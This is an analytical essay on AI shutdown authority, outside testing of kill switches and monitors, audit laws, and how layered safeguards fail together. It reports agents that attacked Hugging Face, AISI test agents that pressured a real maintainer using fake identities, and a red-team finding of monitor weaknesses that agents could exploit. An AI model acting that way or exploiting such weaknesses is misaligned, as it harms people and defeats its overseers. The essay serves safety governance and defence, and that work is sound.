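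Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in an Arabic-language newspaper, describes a California proposal under which a developer would have to contain a problem as soon as it found one. The state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act. Developers would plan with cloud providers how to end training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent bodies would test those plans regularly. A complete shutdown would be the last resort. The newspaper adds that, according to the report, however, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

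Under California's proposal, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of an AI model, before issuing an emergency order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and cancel the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites an Anadolu Agency article. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

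California could therefore act before any harm occurred. The federal bill is less clear about allowing this. But California would probably reserve the power for larger disasters. State law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

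Government also has to hear about the danger in time. The federal bill would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. California's present deadline for critical incidents is also 15 days, and the report recommends 48 hours, or 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. Even a 24-hour deadline would be too slow for the attack on Hugging Face if it began when the company understood what had happened, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had announced it, when the intrusion was already over. Government powers of this kind look more useful against a danger that lasts for days, or a company that refuses to stop, than against a fast attack.

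UA.News reports that California currently has no such power and that the recommendations need legislation. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, told CalMatters that he would work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, 2026.

#### Europe and Asia

Under the EU's AI Act, companies control the stop button for high-risk systems. The provider has to build it, and the business using the system has to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez points out that no public authority is allowed to press the button. National authorities can order a non-compliant system to be withdrawn or recalled, but the operator may have up to fifteen working days to comply, which is reasonable for a faulty product but too long for an emergency. The duties for high-risk systems also take effect later than those for general-purpose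 models.

The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and The Next Web reports that it has had this power since August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw a model if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. Their responsibility therefore continues after release, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

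South Korea has a more direct power, which lets the head of any central government agency require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no body has the job of preparing to use it. He thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely than any other country's. After a serious incident, developers and providers there must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall. The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Its government rejected a kill-switch amendment because models abroad would remain available.

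### Whether a government should hold the switch

An official who can turn off a widely used AI system might do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as punishing a company that has criticised the government, helping its competitor, or suppressing answers the official dislikes. China's rules show that a power to stop AI systems can come close to censorship. Perez describes the stop provisions in those rules as built for information control. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, and regulators may suspend the whole service if the provider refuses to correct the problem.

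The June suspension showed how little a government may disclose. The United States did not publish the order or state its legal basis, and Perez notes that it disclosed no specific national-security finding. This does not show that officials had an improper motive, but outsiders had little information to check whether they did.

California's proposal addresses the objection by requiring officials to meet a demanding standard of evidence, use the least restrictive measure, and end the order when the danger passes. A court could also intervene. These limits would help if officials had to produce their evidence quickly, but a court that sees only a summary of secret intelligence may defer to the government.

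The federal bill offers weaker protection. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but a company seeking reconsideration would have to petition the same Secretary who issued the order. The order would stay in force during the review, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and does not specify when an order ends.

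Suspending every shutdown order during an appeal would let a company keep a dangerous system running by filing a petition, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. A better compromise might be an order that takes effect immediately and lapses after, say, seven days unless a judge renews it. The government could still act quickly, but it would soon have to defend its evidence before an independent judge.

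Rejecting a shutdown law does not remove the danger of abuse, because governments have other powers, such as the export controls US officials used in June. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A well-drafted law could provide that process, but it would constrain officials much less if they could use export controls whenever they failed to meet its conditions. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not prevent this.

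It is also unclear whose judgement to trust. A developer usually knows its model best but loses money when it stops, while a government may lack the technical knowledge to assess the developer's claims. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the reported bypass was, and the public had no independent finding to consult when the order took effect. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a shutdown decision.

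## Independent testing of shutdown controls and monitors

An independent finding can help in a dispute like the one in June only if someone produced it before the dispute. Without one, officials and customers have to take the developer's word, and a sincere developer can still be wrong. For example, OpenAI's staff reported that they had stopped all work with the model behind the Hugging Face attack, then found a version they had missed.

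A company's own check of a shutdown control tends to have the same gaps as the control. If staff stop every copy of an AI system on their inventory and then use the same inventory to confirm the shutdown, any unlisted copy keeps running and the drill still counts as a success. The company also chooses when to hold the drill and whether to publish the result.

A company's claim that its shutdown control works is weak evidence, because companies with faulty controls make the same claim. As an invented example, suppose that half of all companies have a working control, and that 95 percent of these companies say it works, as do 80 percent of companies with a faulty one. A company's claim then raises the chance that its control works from 50 percent to only 54 percent. If an outside tester instead runs a drill that 95 percent of working controls pass, but only 20 percent of faulty ones do, a pass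 raises the chance from 50 percent to 83 percent. A test is therefore most useful when a faulty control would usually fail it.

### What an outside tester does

Suppose the company with the invoice agent hires a tester. Two directors know the date of the drill, but the staff on duty do not. Before the drill, the tester uses the cloud provider's bills and the bank's record of active keys to list the running copies of the agent, without looking at the company's inventory. The tester also sets up a fake supplier with a real bank account and schedules a one-dollar payment to it for Monday.

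At 7 p.m. on Friday, a harmless program with the agent's usual permissions changes the fake supplier's account number, the same change the fraudster's message would have caused. The tester records when the monitor raises an alert, when someone decides to act, when the shutdown command goes out and when the last copy takes its last action. The company's dashboard may turn red as soon as the command goes out, before every copy has stopped, so the tester has to get the time of the last action from another source, such as the bank's log.

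The tester then counts the copies still running, and repeats the count an hour later and the next morning in case backup software has started replacements. On Monday the tester checks whether the dollar has arrived.

In another drill, the tester switches off the console that staff normally use to stop the agent. The company may believe it could also stop the agent through the bank, but nobody will find out whether that backup works if staff can always use the console. Disabling one component at a time also makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

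| Test | What counts as a failure | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drill | Nobody on duty acts, or nobody there has the authority | A senior manager's permission, the staff rota and the power to call off the drill |
| Count of copies | A copy is still working | Bills and network records, straight from the firms that keep them |
| Time to full stop | The last action comes after the harm would have happened | Timed logs that neither the agent nor the staff under test can edit |
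| One component disabled | No other control stops the agent | Administrator rights over the component and a quick way to restore it |
| Planted dangerous behaviour | The monitor misses it, or the alert reaches nobody | Permission to add activity to live traffic, and a view of the monitor's output |
| Queued actions | The test payment goes out | An account or records at the receiving end |

A frontier developer would have to share much more with a tester than an ordinary business would, including a map of where its unreleased models run. An investigator studying why a model misbehaved needs even more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

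### What twelve clean drills prove

Suppose the company holds a drill every month for a year and all twelve succeed. Let *p* be the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a safeguard does not work on an occasion when someone needs it. The chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate that the drills leave open is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

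*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean drills in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

After a year of drills without a failure, the control could still fail in more than one emergency out of five. For longer runs without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives approximately how high the failure rate could still be.

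Showing that a control fails less than 1 percent of the time takes 299 drills without a failure, or about 25 years of monthly drills. A single failure raises the number needed to 473. Even a control that fails only once in 200 attempts, half the 1 percent limit, has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 drills without a failure. The company will also replace the model and much of the software long before the series ends, and results from the old system may not apply to the new one.

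A year of drills is still worthwhile because it will usually expose a bad control. A control that fails half the time has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing all twelve drills, and one that fails a fifth of the time has a 7 percent chance. A failed drill also shows staff what to repair.

The same calculation applies to speed. If the slowest of the twelve drills took nine minutes, the company can be 95 percent confident only that at least 78 percent of stops under the same conditions would take nine minutes or less. Up to 22 percent could take longer, and if the harm takes ten minutes, those stops could all come too late.

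Software can test some parts of a shutdown hundreds of times in a night. For example, it can repeatedly issue a test key, cancel it and try to use it, so the company can soon be fairly sure about that step. The company can't repeat tests that involve people, such as waking the duty officer, nearly as often. After a sensible testing programme, most of the remaining uncertainty will probably be about people and the rarer combinations of faults.

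### Why a drill may not resemble an emergency

The formula is valid only if the drills are a random sample of the emergencies that the company will face, which is rarely true. If every drill takes place on a weekday morning, even 300 of them show little about whether the shutdown would work at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, roughly when OpenAI's alarm came in July. A drill on a replica of the system avoids disrupting customers, but the replica probably leaves out any forgotten copy that a real shutdown would miss.

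People also behave differently in drills. The person who presses the button on a replica knows that no supplier will go unpaid, and may hesitate much longer in a real emergency. After several unannounced drills, staff may start to assume that every alarm is a drill. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on June 27, when responders traced a real warning to a known test and let the test continue.

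In a drill, the program that testers plant does only what they wrote it to do. A real intruder can choose the worst moment to act, and a capable agent may have spent hours preparing before anyone gives the shutdown command. Repeating an easy drill therefore does not measure how the control performs against an opponent. To test that, testers have to look for ways to make the control fail. This search produces a list of weaknesses but no failure rate.

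### METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring

In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents. METR (2026) reports that the company gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available for questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, but METR concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had fixed some of the vulnerabilities by late March. It fixed one bug, which had left some sub-agents' activity unmonitored, within a day of its discovery.

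The details METR published in May are less reassuring. Rein suspected that the system still contained roughly 5 to 20 basic weaknesses that agents could exploit if they knew the right facts. He called one weakness in the monitor "pretty severe" because it was a reliable single point of failure. He also concluded that an agent with information that models can rarely guess could sometimes have set up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company. According to METR, such a copy would have been easy to shut down at first, though Anthropic would have had to know it was there.

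Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, if the monitor had a 20 percent chance of catching each attack, and the attacks differed enough for these chances to be independent, it would catch at least one of ten attacks 89 percent of the time. The monitoring could therefore lead the company to stop a model that misbehaves repeatedly, but it would be an unreliable way to trigger a shutdown during a single fast attack.

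Models were much worse than Rein at finding the weaknesses. He gave them 16 good ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and 16 bad ones, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59 percent, little better than guessing, while a human researcher got about 90 percent of a sample of 12 right. Rein wrote that much of his confidence rested on "security by obscurity", and he expected that misaligned agents with full knowledge of the system could get away with critical exploits. The favourable part of the result could therefore go out of date quickly, because a leak of internal documents would give agents some of this knowledge and a more capable model might work it out.

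METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research ran the test and also found a number of new vulnerabilities. Both tests were of monitoring, so they don't show whether either company could stop every copy of a model in time.

### Tests that reached real people

Testing can cause the kind of harm that a shutdown control is meant to limit. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test, and so did a smaller incident the same month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models.

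AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks on which agents attempt hacking challenges. Internet access was on, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

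In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful.

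The 8 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents exceed the intended limits in tests. The ten runs are not independent, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which led agents to believe that they could not succeed without exceeding the limits. However, some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

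The incident was in effect an unannounced shutdown drill. On the morning of July 28, security software flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. But the behaviour had started on July 25, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test while it ran, so staff stopped the runs up to three days late.

AISI now plans to add monitoring of this kind, restrict internet access more tightly and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It had allowed internet access to find out what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. A test on a sealed network is safer but may underestimate the models' abilities.

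AISI pointed to similar recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results.

A shutdown drill that stops the real invoice agent delays payments, and while the tester has a component switched off, the company is less protected against real fraudsters. The tester should therefore agree on a time limit beforehand and keep a separate way to restore everything.

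Outside testers can also become targets for attackers, since they may hold credentials and lists of unfixed weaknesses. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI could not tell how far the agents in its July tests believed they were in a fictional exercise, and described the evidence as mixed. This makes the results harder to interpret. A test can exaggerate the danger if an agent thinks a real maintainer is part of a game and does things it would otherwise avoid, or hide the danger if the agent recognises the test and behaves well until it ends.

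A long series of clean results can be much less informative if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises 90 percent of them. Only about 30 of 300 clean tests are then informative, so the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour in real use is 9.5 percent, rather than the 1 percent it would be if all 300 were informative. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so they can't correct for this.

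A model may misbehave even when it recognises that it is being tested. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

Even without this problem, results from one setting may not carry over to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that making sure they do is "very difficult". Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that each step from a single model to a system, and then to many agents, adds more sources of variation.

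A model's ability to recognize a test affects a shutdown drill less than a test of the model's character, as long as the control works without the model's cooperation. Recognition matters more when the drill relies on the agent to stop when told or to list its own sub-agents. It also matters when testing a monitor, because an agent that knows it is in a test may not try to evade the monitor. METR avoided this problem by having a person devise the attacks.

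### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the findings

An outside tester who depends on the developer may go easy on it. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators lack uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation takes no compensation for assessing risks, but companies provide the access and free use of models that its work requires. A developer that disliked one report could offer less access for the next without explaining why.

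Access has improved, at least for METR. For a review METR published in October 2025, Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of its own risk report, a draft of an internal critique and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received in earlier projects. All four companies took part voluntarily. Rein's test was also voluntary, since an Anthropic staff member initiated it and the company was free not to invite him.

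Relying on voluntary access is a larger problem after a serious incident. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes two experts who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's permission. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

Letting a developer choose its tester can undo much of the value of the test. In the example at the start of this section, a faulty control had a 20 percent chance of passing an outside drill. Suppose that the company can hire five testers, one after another, and publish only the best result. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes a faulty control is

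1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

Nearly every working control will also get at least one pass, so a published pass now raises the chance that the control works to about 60 percent, compared with 83 percent with one tester. A government could prevent this by assigning the tester, or by requiring the company to file every test it commissions. An assigned tester would also have less reason to please the company in the hope of repeat business. But the government would need to know which testers were competent, and it would have few to choose from. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits.

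Publishing full test results would be unwise because details of a monitor's weaknesses can be used to evade it. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version, and the public later got a summary and extracts. This is reasonable for most of the details, but outsiders have to trust METR and Anthropic that the omissions don't change the conclusion. A regulator with the right to read the full report could check this without making the weaknesses public.

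In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An evaluator who works inside a company every day could hold drills with little warning and would be more likely to hear about a forgotten copy, but might also come to see the staff as colleagues. According to CNBC, it is still unclear who will pay the evaluators, how much access they will get and whom they will report to.

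Evaluators also need employees to speak freely to them. Within weeks of the pledges, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, they will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

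### What the audit laws require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

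SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

The companion law regulates auditors more generally. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not assess their own work or have a relationship with the company that would impair their judgement. They must also disclose in their reports any important gaps in their access, which would show whether a tester could count copies from the cloud bills or had to rely on the company's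 list.

However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited. It bars auditors from seeking a job with that company only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterward. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct by the auditor, but it has no similar protection for a developer's employees who talk to an auditor. Because the law covers controls that state law requires, it may not apply to a drill of a shutdown control that a company installed voluntarily.

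The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which would require audits. The governor had indicated he would sign it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing in California. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also require audits and would license the auditors.

| Arrangement | Must developers undergo it? | Who selects the auditor | Who sees the findings |
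|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly, for large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | The developer; the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency on request; the public in summary |
| Federal discussion draft | Twice a year, for large frontier developers | The developer, from a list of licensed organizations | A federal centre; the public in aggregate |
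| White House document and company pledges | No | Undecided | Undecided |

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own safety framework. If the framework does not require a shutdown drill, the developer could pass without ever holding one. Legislators could prevent this by listing the tests an audit must include.

Licensing would let a government exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. Anthropic has proposed that legislators explore licensing and arrange government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. Evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report and could criticise the developer freely, provided they did not disclose confidential information. Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, which makes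 the proposal more credible, although it could also afford them more easily than a smaller competitor.

Business groups have objected that hardly anyone is available to do the audits. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacks standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. Supporters of audits largely agree that auditors are scarce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so even the people who design the rules for independent evaluation come from the same small pool that developers hire from.

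## How much protection several safeguards give together

An outside tester can measure how often a monitor misses an attack, or how often a shutdown command misses a copy of the AI system. A company with several safeguards also needs to know how often all of them will fail in the same emergency. Multiplying the separate failure rates gives that figure only under conditions that AI systems often don't meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of safeguards but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

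### Steps in a chain and safeguards that back each other up

A shutdown is a chain of steps, and every one of them has to work. Suppose that the monitor watching the invoice agent detects 80 percent of attacks. When it does, the duty officer decides in time on 90 percent of occasions, and when the officer gives the command, it stops the agent 99 percent of the time. The chance that the shutdown works is

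0.80 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.71.

The shutdown therefore succeeds in about 71 percent of attacks. A perfect switch would raise that only to 72 percent, whereas a monitor that detected 90 percent of attacks would raise it to 80 percent.

Containment works differently, because it can prevent the harm even when the shutdown fails. Suppose the bank refuses payments to any account that is not on an approved list, and that this fails in 10 percent of attacks, perhaps because the fraudster has managed to get an account onto the list. The company now loses money only if the shutdown and the list both fail. If the two failures are independent, the chance of this is

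0.287 × 0.10 ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percent. A fairly ordinary safeguard has cut the losses tenfold, which no improvement to the switch could do.

But the failures may well not be independent. A fraudster skilful enough to fool the monitor is probably also better than average at getting onto the approved list. In the worst case, the list fails only in attacks that the shutdown also misses, and the company loses money in 10 percent of attacks instead of 2.9 percent. The company needs to know how often the list fails in the attacks that get past the shutdown. Here that could be as high as 35 percent, and testing the list on its own would not reveal it.

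### How process engineers count layers

Chemical plants and oil refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. Many use layer of protection analysis, a method whose rules date from a 2001 book. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013) places the method between qualitative hazard reviews and fuller quantitative methods. The method estimates risk to roughly the nearest power of ten.

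The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong that could lead to an accident, then multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand. Suppose that the gauge on a fuel tank fails once in ten years, that operators fail to act on a separate alarm one time in 10, and that an automatic valve fails one time in 100. The tank should then overflow

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

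or once in 10,000 years.

An analyst may multiply in this way only if the safeguards qualify as layers. The official British guide *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, published after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires each layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a layer must be able to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm does not qualify by itself because it can't close a valve. By the same standard, neither an AI monitor nor a kill switch is a layer on its own. Together they form one layer if a person or program has the authority to use the switch when the monitor detects danger.

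A layer is independent only if it shares nothing important with the other layers or with whatever started the accident. In the simplest form of the analysis, two safeguards that depend on the same sensor, operator or valve count as one. The guide also permits a more detailed analysis that accepts "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to work out how each part could fail. The underlying international standard, IEC 61511 (adopted in Britain as BS EN 61511), requires designers to assess whether common-cause failures between layers are rare enough for the level of safety they need.

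An auditable layer is one whose performance the company keeps checking, with realistic tests where necessary. Applied to the invoice agent, the conditions give these results:

| Proposed safeguard | Does it count as a layer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor, a duty officer and a way to cancel the agent's key | Yes, as one layer | Together they detect, decide and act |
| A second monitor that alerts the same officer | No | It depends on the same officer and the same switch |
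| A shutdown button alone | No | It detects nothing |
| An instruction to the agent never to change account numbers | No | It relies on the agent, whose misbehaviour is the problem |
| The bank's list of approved accounts | Yes, if neither the agent nor the officer can change it and the company tests it | The bank checks and refuses payments by itself |

Ignoring the rule about shared components leads to large errors. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that also detects 80 percent of attacks, independently of the first. If it counted two complete shutdown layers, it might claim that both fail in only 8 percent of attacks (0.287²). Together the monitors detect 96 percent of attacks, but both rely on the same officer and switch, so the arrangement fails in 14 percent. Even with perfect detection, it would fail in 11 percent.

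The guide also limits the risk reduction that a company can claim. An alarm that runs through a plant's ordinary control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction, however good its record. Analysts should also be wary of manufacturers' figures, which may come from idealised conditions.

These methods have had little influence on AI so far. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced AI developers have made comparatively little use of established risk management, and that some of their safety practices may undermine it. Even in the method's own industry, the British safety regulator HSE (2016) considers it poorly suited to complex systems. HSE also finds it hard to show that an operator is an independent layer of protection when the same person runs the process. The same difficulty arises when an engineer launches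 an AI test and then has to decide whether to halt it.

### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

Engineers have a simple formula for safeguards that are only partly independent. Suppose that two safeguards each have a probability of failure on demand *p*, and that a fraction *b* of each one's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is approximately

((1 − *b*) × *p*)² + *b* × *p*.

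The squared term is the chance that separate failures coincide, and *b* × *p* is the chance of a failure from a shared cause. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 occasions and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, so *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1. The chance of a joint failure is then about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if the failures were independent.

Nearly all of the remaining risk in this example comes from the shared cause, which affects what the company should spend money on:

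| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None (two safeguards, *p* = 1%, *b* = 10%) | 0.108% |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared cause | 0.100% |
| Halve the shared fraction to 5% | 0.059% |
| Make both safeguards ten times as reliable | 0.010% |
| Make the two safeguards fully independent | 0.010% |

A third safeguard of the same kind adds almost no protection here, while making the two existing ones fail independently helps as much as cutting both their failure rates tenfold. Shared causes of failure make less difference when the safeguards are poor. Two that each fail 29 percent of the time would fail together in 8.2 percent of emergencies if they were independent, and in 9.6 percent if a tenth of their failures had a shared cause. Shared causes matter most to a company that already has good safeguards and wants to claim very low risk.

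*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example of how much protection can depend on safeguards failing independently. It compares one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten were independent, they would all fail together once in 10 billion occasions. If 1 percent of their failures came from a cause common to all ten, they would fail together about once in 1,000 occasions, or ten million times as often. That is still ten times safer than the single technique, but the one-in-10-billion figure would not be a sound basis for a safety claim.

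### Where AI safeguards share a cause

If a model does not recognise that a command is dangerous, a monitor built on the same model may not recognise it either when it reads the transcript. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in software development, when one family of models writes a program, defends it and tests it. The three roles share blind spots, so the builder introduces flaws that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

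A monitor from another company should help, but probably less than one would hope. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have also found correlated errors between models from different vendors. Human programmers make correlated errors as well. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

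Shared infrastructure is easier to find and fix. In July, OpenAI's agents got past several of OpenAI's safeguards through one package server. A company might find that its monitor, sandbox controls and shutdown console all depend on the same log-in system, so an outage or one stolen administrator password could disable all three.

A common cause is harder to spot in how people work. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from aviation and other industries to an AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. In their model, one set of policies determines what the agent may do, how carefully people review its code and when the monitor raises an alert. A team with a deadline grants a few exceptions to the permissions, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leaves the review requirements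 unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure and weaken the safeguards. After some months, a problem that gets past one safeguard may get past them all.

A new model can have the same effect overnight, because the company calibrated its monitors to the old one.

The system under test may also write some of its own safety tools. In the scenario Carlucci and colleagues describe, an agent writes tests and documentation as well as code, and people gradually come to judge its later work against its earlier work. If the invoice agent had written the check on supplier records, the check might accept whatever account number the agent had entered last. Human review is also less independent than it seems, because reviewers usually read the agent's explanation of a change before or alongside the change itself and may confirm the explanation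 instead of examining the code. The researchers worked from public documents about a generic developer, so they have shown how these failures could happen, not that they have happened.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* summarises an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The defences, which included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal state, all protected one model against one adaptive attacker. Attacks that beat one defence tended to beat the others. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences the researchers could compare, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means two defences always fail together. More attacks got past the whole set than the researchers would have predicted by multiplying the individual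 failure rates.

If two defences each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. That share rises to 3.7 percent if their failures have a correlation of 0.30, and to 7.8 percent if the correlation is 0.75.

The defences need not share any component for this to happen. When the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty, almost all of the correlation disappeared. Suppose that 90 percent of attacks are easy to catch, and each defence misses 4 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are hard, and each defence misses 64 percent of those. Each defence still misses 10 percent overall. But even if luck alone decides which defence catches which attack within each group, both defences miss

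0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² ≈ 4.2 percent

of attacks, over four times the independent figure. The hard cases account for nearly all of it, much as a monitor that misses the same 20 of 40 staged attacks on every run gains little from running again. A company that wants to know how its safeguards perform together should therefore test them together, and on hard attacks.

### Why an adversary makes it worse

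A fraudster looks for an attack that works, so failures under attack are not random like those of a worn valve. Suppose testers try 20 kinds of attack, and the monitor misses one kind while the approved list fails against two. Their average failure rates are 5 and 10 percent, so if the failures were independent, 0.5 percent of attacks would get past both. But if the kind that beats the monitor also beats the list, attacks chosen at random succeed 5 percent of the time, and a fraudster who knows which kind to use succeeds every time.

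An attacker who can learn from failed attempts can also defeat the safeguards one at a time. Suppose three independent safeguards each block 90 percent of attempts. An attacker guessing blindly would need about 1,000 attempts to get past all three. But if the error messages show which safeguard blocked each attempt, the attacker can find a version that passes the first, keep that part and move on to the next. That takes about 10 attempts for each safeguard, or 30 altogether. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports tests in which an attacker with repeated attempts could get past about half of the protections.

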